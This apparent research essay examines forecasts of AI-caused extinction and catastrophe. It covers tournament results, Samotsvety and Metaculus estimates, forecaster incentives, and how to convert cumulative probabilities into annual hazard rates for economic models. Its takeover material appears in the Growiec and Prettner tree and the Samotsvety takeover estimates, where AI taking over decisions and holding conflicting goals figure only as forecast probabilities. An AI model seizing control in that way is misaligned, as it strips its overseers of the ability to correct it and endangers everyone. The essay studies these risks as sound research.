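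The institute accepted the criticism and changed the wording in the report and its announcement. The institute now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The error doesn't affect the catastrophe forecasts of 2026, which are ordinary probabilities under a stated assumption. But anyone who averages those forecasts using 23% and 28% as scenario probabilities repeats the error.

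### Metaculus and Samotsvety

Two other sources give forecasts that are either between those of the experts and the superforecasters or above both. Metaculus is a website that combines predictions from anyone who registers. Hadshar quotes its 2023 forecasts of 3.99% for an AI-caused 10% catastrophe by 2100 and 1.9% for extinction, which are about two and five times the superforecasters' medians.

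Samotsvety, a small group with a strong record in forecasting competitions, published estimates in October 2024 of the chance that AI would kill more than a million people in a single year within the next ten years. Six members answered 10%, 1%, 40%, 16%, 2% and 35%, and the group's combined figure was 9.7%. The member who answered 40% estimated a 40% chance that superintelligence would arrive within ten years, with a 70% chance of a million deaths if it did and 20% if it didn't, which gives 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4.

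These estimates can't be converted into a risk of extinction. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, and a catastrophe that killed 10% of people would involve roughly 800 times as many deaths. Samotsvety also counted an event under every category it fitted, so if an army used an AI-invented biological weapon in a world war, the event would count under AI, biological weapons and war.

Thirteen members of the group had earlier given a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, assuming that no catastrophe happened before the necessary kind of AI was developed. Takeover is also a different event from extinction, but the estimate is hard to reconcile with 0.38%. These people have excellent forecasting records too, and their AI estimates are closer to those of the worried experts. An economist who picks the superforecasters' number because accurate forecasters are sceptical about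 AI risk is leaving this group out.

### Who took part

The experts and superforecasters still differed widely after four months of argument, and they may have differed before it began. The institute recruited experts through organisations that work on existential risk, university departments, company laboratories, blogs and Twitter. The call on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked people to register by answering questions about their views on existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

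Dropout may have widened the gap between experts and superforecasters. A commenter on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of the experts left during the tournament, against 19% of the superforecasters. Superforecasters already saw themselves as people who enter forecasting tournaments, but spending a summer on one was unusual for a professor. The experts who stayed were therefore probably unusually open to odd ideas, and the commenter suspected that this also made them readier to accept arguments about extinction. The commenter suggested checking this with personality tests. The direction of the bias is a guess without the missing experts' answers, although the lower figures from the broader 2026 panel are consistent with an upward bias in the experts' estimates.

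People who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks. Differences in knowledge about AI alone would not explain this. Some participants seem to think civilization is more fragile in general, and their high AI estimates partly reflect that belief.

### Base rates and mechanisms

The reasons teams wrote down during the tournament show two ways of thinking about an event that has never happened. Sceptics argued that killing everyone would be hard because millions of people live in remote places, an AI would gain little for the effort of hunting them down, and humans would defend themselves. Worried participants listed ways it could happen, such as engineered diseases, nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains and technologies not yet invented. They argued that several of these might become available to an AI that had improved itself, and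 that it might need to succeed only once.

In the 2023 collaboration, the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the fate of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and inferred that a less intelligent species does badly when a more intelligent one appears. Both groups appealed to history but disagreed about what advanced AI resembles, which history can't settle because advanced AI does not exist yet.

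The concerned group also trusted arguments with several logical steps more than the sceptics did. A commenter on the institute's post about the project attributed this to the position they had to defend, because someone who predicts a break with history has to explain how it would happen, while a sceptic can point out that it never has. Another replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong whoever has to make them, and that failing to persuade people with good predictive records is a strong sign of a weak argument. That reply has some force, but a third commenter noted that the concerned group had argued that survival requires many things to go right, some of which seem unlikely. On that view, it is the sceptics who need the long argument.

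### When advanced AI arrives

Superforecasters who doubted that AGI would exist by 2100 would naturally give a low chance that it kills everyone by then. To test whether this explained the gap, the institute ran a survey after the tournament that asked people to assume AGI arrives by 2070, and 78 superforecasters and just over 20 AI experts answered. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so different dates for AGI explain only a little of the gap.

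Adding another century made more difference. The median probabilities of extinction by 2200, still assuming AGI by 2070, were 3% and 7%. As in the 2023 collaboration, the superforecasters thought a long time could pass between the arrival of very capable AI and any disaster.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the two groups on its standing panel forecast similar progress on most questions, though experts tend to expect more where they disagree. In 2022 the median superforecaster gave AGI only a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. AI has since improved faster than the superforecasters expected, so their 0.38% estimate rests partly on a view of timing that may be out of date. Economists who use it may be using a lower figure than the superforecasters would give today.

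### No payoff for being right

Forecasters who care about their reputations have a reason to give low estimates of the risk of human extinction, because nobody would be left to credit them for predicting it correctly. If humanity survives to 2100, a forecaster who said 0.1% will look wiser than one who said 25%.

Even if these forecasts could be scored in 2100, the scores would give forecasters little reason to rethink their estimates of extinction risk. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't, so lower is better. If humanity survives, the superforecaster's 0.38% scores 0.000014 and the expert's 3% scores 0.0009. A 30% forecast for an ordinary event that doesn't happen scores 0.09, a hundred times the expert's score.

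Reciprocal scoring was meant to address this problem, and the people who scored best on it gave lower risk estimates. The median estimate for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of experts, though the latter group had only five people. Hadshar warns against reading much into this. Superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' answers. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. The method also can't reward someone for knowing something that nobody else has noticed.

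Karger and colleagues think forecasters failed to converge partly because the outcomes were so far away. Rational people weighing the same evidence should have moved towards each other, but people who look for confirmation of their existing beliefs will not, and they risk less embarrassment by holding on when the outcome is more distant. The researchers found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts on long-range questions but not on short-range ones, and overestimated how worried other people were. This is evidence against the high estimates, but it doesn't show that the low ones are unbiased. Sceptics of extinction by 2100 have even less embarrassment to fear, because nobody would be left to see that they were wrong.

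Other motives are harder to measure. A commenter on the collaboration argued that people who work on AI safety have more at stake, because they are among the most important people in history if they are right, while a superforecaster loses little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. That seems plausible, but superforecasters also have a professional identity to protect, built on not being carried away by dramatic stories.

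### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament*, found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Three of the questions were about AI's results on benchmarks (tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading of long texts), and a fourth was about the year in which AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Across these four questions, superforecasters had on average given the actual outcomes a 9.7% chance, and experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

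On climate technology, by contrast, both groups overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. This may partly explain why the two groups were similarly accurate overall. Neither group beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend.

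The institute sorted participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their views on long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the most accurate participants did not give clearly higher or lower estimates for 2100. This is not very surprising, because predicting extinction is very different from predicting a benchmark score in 2024. The test was also small, with 38 questions, only a few of them about AI.

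More of the questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, that will support the experts' view of the speed of AI progress. It will be weaker evidence about extinction, because the superforecasters had also estimated that risk on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. Their median was 1%, still a third of the experts' estimate without that assumption.

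## From a cumulative probability to an annual rate

The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 3% chance of extinction by 2100, but an annual growth model needs a rate for each year. The conversion takes one line of algebra and an assumption about timing that the forecasters did not make.

### The formula

Suppose the hazard rate, h, is the same in every year. Cut a period of T years into n short steps. Humanity survives each step with a probability of about 1 − hT/n, and it survives the whole period only if it survives every step, so the chance of that is (1 − hT/n) multiplied by itself n times. As the steps get shorter, the product approaches

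S(T) = exp(−hT)

where S(T) is the survival probability and exp is the exponential function. Jones uses the same expression in his simple model. Someone who gives a cumulative probability P has also given a survival probability of 1 − P. Setting 1 − P equal to exp(−hT) and taking natural logarithms gives

h = −ln(1 − P) / T

For 5% over 100 years, −ln(0.95) is 0.0513, and dividing by 100 gives about 0.051% a year.

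Health economists routinely make this conversion, because a clinical trial may report how many patients relapsed within five years while their model moves patients between health states every year. Australia's Pharmaceutical Benefits Advisory Committee, which advises the government on which medicines to subsidise, tells drug companies to convert cumulative probabilities to match the length of the model's cycle (*Model transition probabilities or variables, transformation and extrapolation*, 2016).

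A hazard rate h gives a probability of catastrophe within one year of 1 − exp(−h), which is lower than h. The difference is negligible for small risks, since a hazard of 1% gives an annual probability of 0.995%. But a hazard of 40% gives an annual probability of only 33%, so a modeller who works in whole years has to use the probability, not the rate. Even people who know the definitions still confuse the two, according to *Rates and probabilities in economic modelling*, a guide for health economists.

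*Progressive health states and transition probabilities in pediatric dental caries*, a review of studies of children's tooth decay, states that the conversion assumes a constant hazard, independent events, and a process with no memory, so that a long period without trouble makes the next year neither safer nor more dangerous. These assumptions are all doubtful for advanced AI. Systems may become more capable and harder to control, or people may learn to run them safely.

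The formula also assumes that extinction has only one possible cause. If humanity has a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 and AI accounts for half of it, the hazard from AI is half of −ln(0.94)/78, slightly more than the formula gives for a 3% chance. The two rates differ by less than 2%, so a modeller can ignore the difference unless the total risk is large.

### Dividing by the number of years

Many people would simply divide the probability by the number of years. The table compares that shortcut with the formula.

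| Cumulative probability | Period | Probability ÷ years | Hazard per year | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 years | 0.50% | 0.51% | Median AI researcher, if the modeller assumes ten years |
| 5% | 20 years | 0.25% | 0.26% | The same answer, if the modeller assumes twenty |
| 5% | 100 years | 0.050% | 0.051% | Median AI researcher, 100-year wording |
| 14.4% | 100 years | 0.14% | 0.16% | Mean AI researcher, 100-year wording |
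| 0.38% | 78 years | 0.0049% | 0.0049% | Median superforecaster, 2022 |
| 3% | 78 years | 0.038% | 0.039% | Median AI expert, 2022 |
| 10% | 100 years | 0.10% | 0.11% | Toby Ord, existential catastrophe from unaligned AI |
| 10% | 10 years | 1.0% | 1.05% | Geoffrey Hinton, to the BBC |
| 70% | 3 years | 23% | 40% | Marcus Williams, with no regulation or slowdown |

The shortcut always gives a rate that is too low. When the probability is small, the proportional error is about half the probability, so a 5% probability gives a rate about 2.5% too low, which is trivial next to the disagreements between forecasters. The error is much larger for high probabilities. Williams forecast a 70% risk over three years, but a planner who used the shortcut's rate of 23% a year would calculate a risk of only 50% over that period. The shortcut therefore barely changes the estimates of optimists but understates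 those of the most worried people.

It fails in the other direction too. Jones's 1% a year, multiplied by 150 years, comes to 150% instead of the correct 78%.

### Totals mistaken for rates

A worse mistake is to put a cumulative probability into a model as if it were an annual rate. Using the researchers' 5% as an annual hazard implies a 50% chance that humanity dies out within 14 years and a 99% chance that it does so within a century. The researchers who answered 5% to the 100-year question thought survival was 95% likely. Five per cent a year is also far above the 2% at which Jones's planner refuses to use AI at all, so this mistake alone would make the model reject AI.

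A large risk can also look small when people mistake an annual rate for a total. Aird (2020) collected published estimates of existential risk in a public spreadsheet and converted those with a stated period into both annual and hundred-year figures. The conversion changes the order of the estimates. Ord put the total risk from all causes at about 17% by 2120. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of extinction at 30% or more over five centuries, and 30% over that period is only about 7% per century. The smallest figure, 0.3–0.4% a year, comes from a 2009 book by Wells and works out at nearly 30% per century, the highest of the three.

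Uncertainty in an annual rate can make the cumulative probability over a long period almost meaningless. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, cite an estimate of the annual probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia, with a 90% confidence range from 0.001% to 7%. If the rate stayed constant for a century, the corresponding range for the cumulative probability would be 0.1% to 99.9%.

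Some published annual rates were not meant as forecasts. Rowe and Beard warn that people often produce risk figures for other purposes, such as setting a discount rate (the rate at which a model reduces the weight of future welfare), and that these are easy to misapply. Aird left out the figure in the *Stern Review* on the economics of climate change because its purpose was not to estimate the risk. An economist looking for a hazard rate will find such figures convenient because they are already annual and need no conversion.

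### How much the horizon matters

Hinton's 10% and Ord's 10% differ by a factor of ten as annual rates, because Hinton's covers a decade and Ord's covers a century. Ord's estimate also includes disasters that leave survivors. Using the mean of the AI researchers' 100-year answers instead of the 5% median triples the rate, but applying that 5% to ten years instead of a hundred multiplies it by ten. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of catastrophe within ten years, and expects the same hazard to continue, should give about 40% for the century.

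An undated estimate, such as the researchers' most quoted 5%, can't be converted to an annual rate until the modeller chooses a period. For example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2002 that the chance of an existential disaster was probably at least 25%, but he gave no date. In the spreadsheet, Aird entered a question mark for the number of years, and the annual column shows an error message.

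A modeller can treat an undated estimate as covering a century, but should state that assumption. Someone who gives an undated 5% may instead mean the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. A constant hazard cannot match that answer, because any constant rate above zero makes a catastrophe certain eventually, so the hazard has to fall towards zero at some point.

Suppose the hazard halves every 20 years and the total risk over all time is 5%. For the declining rates to add up to that total, the hazard must start at about 0.18% a year. It must start at 0.36% if it halves every 10 years, and at 0.07% if it halves every 50 years. An undated 5% therefore does not determine an annual rate. But a falling hazard can keep the total risk at 5% over an unlimited future, which a constant rate cannot do.

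Rowe and Beard note that policymakers and the media often turn a range into a single prediction by taking its middle or one of its ends. Copying Evan Hubinger's "above 10%" into a table as "10%" likewise turns a lower limit into a point estimate.

### Forecasts for several dates

If people forecast the same event for several dates, the modeller can calculate a separate hazard for each interval. Let S1 be the survival probability at the earlier date and S2 the survival probability at the later one. Then

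h = ln(S1 / S2) / years between the dates

Dividing S2 by S1 gives the probability of surviving the interval, conditional on having survived to its start. A hazard rate requires the same condition.

Hadshar reports median extinction forecasts from the 2022 tournament's AI experts that correspond to survival probabilities of 0.9998 for 2030, 0.989 for 2050 and 0.97 for 2100. Between 2030 and 2050, the hazard is ln(0.9998/0.989)/20, or 0.054% a year. Between 2050 and 2100, it is ln(0.989/0.97)/50, or 0.039% a year. The next table gives rates calculated the same way for the other forecasts, counting from 2022 for the tournament and from mid-2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel.

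| Median forecast | To 2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 | One constant rate to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction, superforecasters, 2022 | 0.00001% | 0.0015% | 0.0070% | 0.0049% |
| AI extinction, AI experts, 2022 | 0.0025% | 0.054% | 0.039% | 0.039% |
| AI-caused 10% catastrophe, AI experts, 2022 | 0.044% | 0.24% | 0.15% | 0.16% |
| AI-caused 10% catastrophe, panel experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.018% | 0.046% | 0.020% | 0.027% |
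| AI-caused 10% catastrophe, panel experts, 2026, rapid progress | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% | 0.14% |

All figures are hazards per year.

In the rapid scenario, the panel's experts expected a hazard of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and about half that afterwards. A constant rate would put the risk of a 10% catastrophe by 2050 at 3.4%, below their median of 5%. For the superforecasters, a constant rate gives a 0.14% risk of extinction by 2050, more than four times the 0.03% they forecast.

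A constant rate closely matches the tournament's AI experts' extinction forecast for 2050, giving 1.09% compared with their 1.1%. It is inaccurate only before 2030, when it gives 0.31% compared with their 0.02%. An economist can therefore use one rate for the experts' forecast after 2030 with little error, but a constant rate misrepresents when the superforecasters expected the danger.

If progress is rapid by 2030, the hazard in the panel's forecasts is more than twelve times as high before 2030 as in the slow scenario, and still about five times as high between 2050 and 2100. The experts therefore expected rapid progress to make later decades more dangerous as well, rather than only bringing the same danger forward. But a model that starts the risk on the day advanced AI arrives would need more information about timing than these dates provide.

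The rate changes suddenly at 2030 and 2050 because those are the question's dates, not because anyone forecast that the danger would halve at the start of 2051. A modeller could draw a smooth curve through the three points, but this would add no information, and different curves would give different rates for 2040.

### Medians are not one person's forecast

The rates in the last table come from medians, and the person with the median answer for 2050 may not be the person with the median answer for 2100. Consider three invented forecasters:

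| | By 2050 | By 2100 | Hazard per year, 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1% | 20% | 0.43% |
| Ben | 5% | 6% | 0.02% |
| Chloe | 8% | 9% | 0.02% |
| Median of each column | 5% | 9% | 0.09% if calculated from the two medians |

The medians for the two dates imply a hazard of 0.09% a year after 2050, which is four times what Ben and Chloe expect and a fifth of what Anna expects. The median of the three people's own hazards is 0.02%. A modeller with access to the individual answers could calculate each person's hazards first and then combine them, though combining them has its own difficulties.

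Medians cannot imply a negative hazard if the same people answer for every date and nobody gives a lower cumulative probability for a later one. If the people change, they can. The superforecasters' 0.38% for AI-caused extinction by 2100 falls to 0.225% if only the 78 who answered the follow-up survey are counted, which lowers the constant rate from 0.005% to 0.003% a year although nobody changed an answer. Taking the 2050 figure from one group and the 2100 figure from another could therefore create a rise or fall in the hazard that no forecaster expected.

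Rounding also affects the difference between two answers more than either answer alone. The panel's 1%, 5% and 10% are all round numbers. If the median expert's real view for 2100 was anywhere between 7.5% and 12.5%, and the 5% for 2050 was exact, the hazard after 2050 was between 0.05% and 0.16% a year. The hazard would have stayed at 0.2% only if the answer for 2100 had been about 14%. The fall after 2050 is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

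### After the forecast ends

In a model with an unlimited future, a constant rate keeps adding risk after the last date the forecasters considered. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance of extinction within 75 years, which equals a constant rate of 0.14% a year. If that rate continues for another 75 years, the total risk reaches 19%, a figure the forecaster did not endorse.

The tournament's follow-up survey, which assumed AGI by 2070, allows a rare test of such an extension because it asked about both 2100 and 2200. A constant annual rate that produces the experts' 6% between 2022 and 2100 would produce 13% by 2200, nearly twice their median of 7%. Their answers imply a hazard of about 0.011% a year in the 22nd century, about a seventh of the average rate before 2100. The question did not specify AI as the cause, so this small increase also includes every other danger.

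Extending the superforecasters' 1% for 2100 in the same way gives 2.3% by 2200, below their median of 3%. A constant rate therefore overstates the experts' later risk and understates the superforecasters'. Only about 20 experts answered, and the answers are medians with all the problems above. Still, the experts apparently see advanced AI as bringing a dangerous period that humanity either survives or doesn't, so a permanent hazard describes their view badly.

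Extrapolation matters even when the planner can stop the AI. A 10% risk within a decade is equivalent to a constant hazard of 1.05% a year. At that rate, Jones's planner with logarithmic utility would run the AI for about 35 years, by which time the cumulative risk would have reached 31%. The forecast covers only the first ten of those years. Estimates for very short periods, such as Williams's three years, require even more extrapolation. The reviewers of the tooth-decay studies avoided this by converting everything to the longest period in their data, because repeatedly extrapolating a short-period probability can magnify a temporary fluctuation.

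The effect of continuing the hazard beyond the forecast period depends on the discount rate. Suppose a planner expects constant living standards and a 10% risk of extinction over 75 years. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the risk removes 7% of the future's value if the hazard ends after 75 years and 12% if it continues forever. At 3%, the losses are 4.0% and 4.5%. The assumption about risk after the forecast period therefore matters most to economists who give great weight to distant generations.

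Australia's Pharmaceutical Benefits Advisory Committee (PBAC) has rules for a similar problem. Drug trials usually end while many patients are still alive, so companies have to extrapolate survival beyond the data. They must justify where extrapolation begins and test other starting points. They must also fit several curves, including ones with constant, rising and falling hazards, and discuss whether the predictions are plausible. A drug company can compare its curves with what happened to real patients, but nobody can do that for human extinction, so an economist has more reason to report results for several hazard shapes.

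For the panel's rapid scenario, that could mean three assumptions about the hazard after 2100. If it drops to zero, the probability of a 10% catastrophe by 2200 stays at 10%. If it halves every 50 years, the probability rises to about 14%, and if it stays at its 2050–2100 level, to 19%. All three assumptions are consistent with the experts' estimates through 2100.

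## Matching the event and the arrival of advanced AI

A 10% chance of human extinction within 75 years gives a hazard rate of 0.14% a year, and so does a 10% chance, over the same period, of a disaster that kills at least one person in ten. An economist cannot tell from the rate alone which event the forecaster had in mind, or whether the forecast assumed that advanced AI would arrive. The economist has to match both to the growth model before using the rate.

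### Extinction and lesser disasters

Based on the 2022 tournament, an economist who treats a 10% catastrophe as extinction overstates the risk of extinction by a factor of four to six. The forecast probability of extinction there was 25% of the probability of a 10% catastrophe for AI experts and 18% for superforecasters. Applying these ratios to the 2026 panel's 10% probability of catastrophe by 2100 under rapid progress gives an extinction risk of 1.8% to 2.5%. One group's ratio may not fit another group's forecast, but using it is more accurate than assuming that nobody survives.

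Leaving out survivable disasters would understate the loss, because a planner who adds up welfare also counts those deaths. Suppose that disasters short of extinction kill 30% of people on average. With the experts' ratio, the average catastrophe then kills 25% × 1 + 75% × 0.3, or about 48% of people, so a 10% chance of catastrophe is roughly as bad as a 5% chance of extinction. The 30% is a guess, and the calculation leaves out the hardship of the survivors and the possibility that the population recovers.

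In some models, extinction and survivable disasters have opposite effects on interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish explain in a forum post on AI and interest rates that people who expect extinction have no reason to save, so lenders become scarce and rates rise. People who expect a disaster they may survive save more as a precaution, which economists think lowers rates. Entering a 10% catastrophe as extinction in such a model would make rates move in the wrong direction.

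For AI Impacts' questions that combine extinction with disempowerment, the modeller has to guess the split. If extinction accounts for half of a 5% answer, and disempowered people keep half of their welfare, the answer is equivalent to a 3.75% chance of extinction. Entering 2.5% would assume no welfare loss from disempowerment. A model that measures welfare only by consumption would also show no loss if the AI systems in charge kept people well supplied.

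*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the academic version of the interest-rate work, has this mismatch. It defines unaligned AI as technology that causes human extinction, but to show how seriously researchers take that danger, it cites a median of 10% from a question in AI Impacts' 2022 survey that also covered disempowerment. That question asked specifically about loss of control, and it drew higher answers than the survey's more general version. The paper's theoretical results do not depend on the figure.

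Forecasts can also differ in the causes they cover. Growiec and Prettner count only disasters that follow an AI takeover and note that accidents and deliberate misuse would add to the total. AI Impacts' general wording, "future AI advances causing" extinction, covers all of these. Adopting the technology brings misuse as well as growth, so the wider wording suits an adoption model better.

### Futures where advanced AI never arrives

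If AI can cause the catastrophe only after advanced AI has arrived, then

P(doom) = P(arrival) × P(doom given arrival)

Suppose a forecaster gives advanced AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2100 and, if it arrives, a 10% chance of killing everyone by then. Her unconditional forecast is 4%. Suppose also that the planner in a growth model should refuse AI if the risk is above a cutoff of 5%. The planner needs the risk if AI arrives, which the forecaster puts at 10%, so the planner should refuse. An economist who uses the 4% will wrongly conclude that the planner should accept.

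Other models already treat arrival as uncertain and apply a risk when it happens. If the economist gives such a model a 40% chance of arrival and a 4% risk on arrival, the total risk is 1.6%, because this counts the arrival probability twice. The right input is again the conditional risk of 10%, which gives the forecaster's total of 4%. The 10% figure is too high only in a model that imposes the risk whether or not AI arrives.

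Dividing an unconditional forecast by the chance of arrival gives the conditional forecast, provided the dates match. In the follow-up survey, the tournament's superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. Dividing that by their 13% chance of AGI by 2070 gives 1.7%, but their median forecast on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070 was only 1%. The division gives too high a figure because the 0.225% includes disasters after AGI arrives between 2070 and 2100, while the 13% leaves those arrivals out.

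The correction is large for people who doubt that advanced AI will come and small for people who expect it soon. Growiec and Prettner cite Metaculus forecasts of a median arrival date of 2032 and a roughly 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Forecasters with such an early median presumably think arrival before 2100 is very likely, so their conditional risk is not much more than 3%.

### Growiec and Prettner's tree

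Growiec and Prettner break P(doom) into four probabilities. Transformative AI arrives within the chosen period with probability p1. If it arrives, it takes over the most important decisions with probability p2. If it takes over, its goals conflict with human flourishing with probability p3. If its goals are good at first, p4 is the probability that it can't correct them when circumstances change or its own goals drift. Doom can follow either from bad goals at the start or from good goals that go wrong later, so

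p(doom) = p1p2p3 + p1p2(1 − p3)p4

The paper's row for the superforecasters sets p1 at 0.2 and the other three probabilities at 0.1. The first route contributes 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.2%, and the second contributes 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.18%. These add up to the tournament's 0.38%. Dividing 0.38% by p1 gives 1.9%, the risk once transformative AI has arrived. Dividing 1.9% by p2 gives 19%, the risk once it has taken over. The same steps work for the paper's other scenarios.

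| Growiec and Prettner's scenario | p1, p2, p3, p4 | p(doom) | Given arrival | Given takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nothing Ever Changes" (superforecasters' total) | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.38% | 1.9% | 19% |
| "Grok Will Know Better" | 1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 15% | 15% | 19% |
| "Machines of Loving Grace" | 1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 | 20% | 20% | 65% |
| "Radically Agnostic" | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 19% | 38% | 75% |

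The first two rows differ forty-fold in p(doom), although an AI takeover is equally dangerous in both. The last two rows have almost the same p(doom) but imply very different risks once advanced AI exists.

The right column for a model depends on the growth it assumes. In this framework, growth explodes only after a takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. Time in the model also starts at the takeover. The superforecasters' risk to pair with explosive growth is therefore 19%, fifty times the usually quoted figure. The 1.9% applies to a mixture of a 10% chance of explosive growth and a 90% chance of a milder acceleration with no existential risk from AI.

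Growiec and Prettner say that, to their knowledge, nobody had elicited expert estimates of the four probabilities. They describe the values as their own illustrations, which readers should not attribute to the people whose totals they match, so the values are not evidence of what superforecasters think. Other values fit the 0.38% total equally well. For example, with p1 at 0.8, p2 at 0.1 and the last two at 0.024 each, the risk given arrival drops to 0.5% and the risk given takeover to 5%. A high p1 is plausible, since even the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration, most of them superforecasters, expected very capable AI by 2100. The closest thing to a direct estimate of the risk given arrival is the follow-up survey's 1%, about half of the tree's 1.9%.

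### A one-off risk with an unknown date

Many economists would accept that the danger comes mainly when advanced AI arrives but would not know when that will be. A one-off risk on an uncertain date behaves like a hazard that changes over time. Let F(t) be the probability that advanced AI has arrived by year t, and f(t) the rate at which that probability is growing, known as its density. Each arrival brings a one-off risk q. The chance that the catastrophe has happened by year t is then qF(t), and the survival probability is 1 − qF(t). In a short interval dt the catastrophe happens with probability q f(t) dt. Dividing by the interval and by the chance of having survived to its start gives the hazard:

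h(t) = q f(t) / (1 − qF(t))

Suppose q is 10% and advanced AI, if it has not arrived yet, arrives at a rate of 5% a year.

| Years from now | Chance AI has arrived | Cumulative probability of catastrophe | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.50% |
| 10 | 39% | 3.9% | 0.32% |
| 20 | 63% | 6.3% | 0.20% |
| 50 | 92% | 9.2% | 0.045% |

The hazard falls over time because the longer humanity survives, the more likely it is that AI has already arrived and done no fatal harm. If humanity is still alive after 20 years, there is a 39% chance that AI has not arrived and a 61% chance that it has. Risk remains only in the first case, so the annual hazard is 39% of 5% of 10%, or about 0.2%. The cumulative risk never exceeds 10%. A modeller who kept the initial 0.5% as a constant rate would get a cumulative risk of 22% after 50 years.

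This hazard is an average over futures with and without advanced AI. People in year 20 will know whether advanced AI exists, and their risk will be either 0.5% a year or zero. The average is good enough for a calculation in which growth does not depend on AI. But if AI also speeds up growth, the risk and the faster growth begin together, and a model that combines an average hazard with an average growth rate loses that connection. It is safer to draw a random arrival date in the model and apply both q and the faster growth from then on.

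### Interest rates

In a forum post, Chow and colleagues asked what real (after-inflation) interest rates would be if investors believed common forecasts about AI. They combined a yearly probability that advanced AI arrives with the risk if it does. The probability of arrival, smoothed from a 2022 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, was 2% a year until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052. For the chance that AI is unaligned if it is developed, they used 15%, the median estimate of the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund. They assumed that unaligned AI kills everyone and that aligned AI raises growth from 1.8% to 30% a year.

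These inputs give about a 63% chance of arrival by 2052 and a 9.5% chance of extinction. The formula for h(t) then gives a hazard of 0.3% a year at the start, about 0.44% in 2037 and 0.25% in 2052. The hazard falls after 2037 even though the yearly chance of arrival stays at 4%, again because AI has probably already arrived.

Their model put the 30-year real rate at 2.8% without any prospect of transformative AI and at 5.9% with it. The risk on arrival explained little of this increase, since raising the chance of misalignment from 0% to 100% moved the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Someone who expects ten years of 30% growth will be about 14 times richer, and with logarithmic utility an extra dollar will be worth a fourteenth as much to them, so they have almost as little reason to save as someone who expects to be dead. The probability of arrival mattered far more. The baseline's 45% chance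 of transformative AI by 2043 added three percentage points to the rate, while a 10% chance added half a point.

By contrast, the risk itself is decisive for Jones's planner. An economist therefore needs to be careful about q when modelling adoption, but not when modelling bond yields.

Any arrival probabilities inferred from market interest rates with the same model depend on its assumptions. The US 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, from which Chow and colleagues inferred that investors either did not expect transformative AI soon or were wrong. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University, in which investors differ from one another and the risk-free rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. The 2023 paper by Chow and colleagues also describes a case in which new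 goods keep extra income as valuable as before, so aligned AI would leave rates unchanged and only the fear of extinction would raise them.

The paper defines δ as the probability of death, but its equation works only if δ is the probability of survival, which is how the paper's next paragraphs use it. If the probability of death is 1%, a modeller who reuses the equation with the stated definition would enter 1% instead of 99%.

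### Slow and rapid progress

The 2026 panel forecast risks directly under stated conditions, so its conditional estimates don't need to be calculated by division. Its experts put the chance of a 10% catastrophe by 2100 at 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. Because slow progress doesn't remove the risk, a planner choosing between the two should weigh the eight-point difference. Applying the tournament's extinction ratios to that difference gives 1.4 to 2 percentage points of extinction risk.

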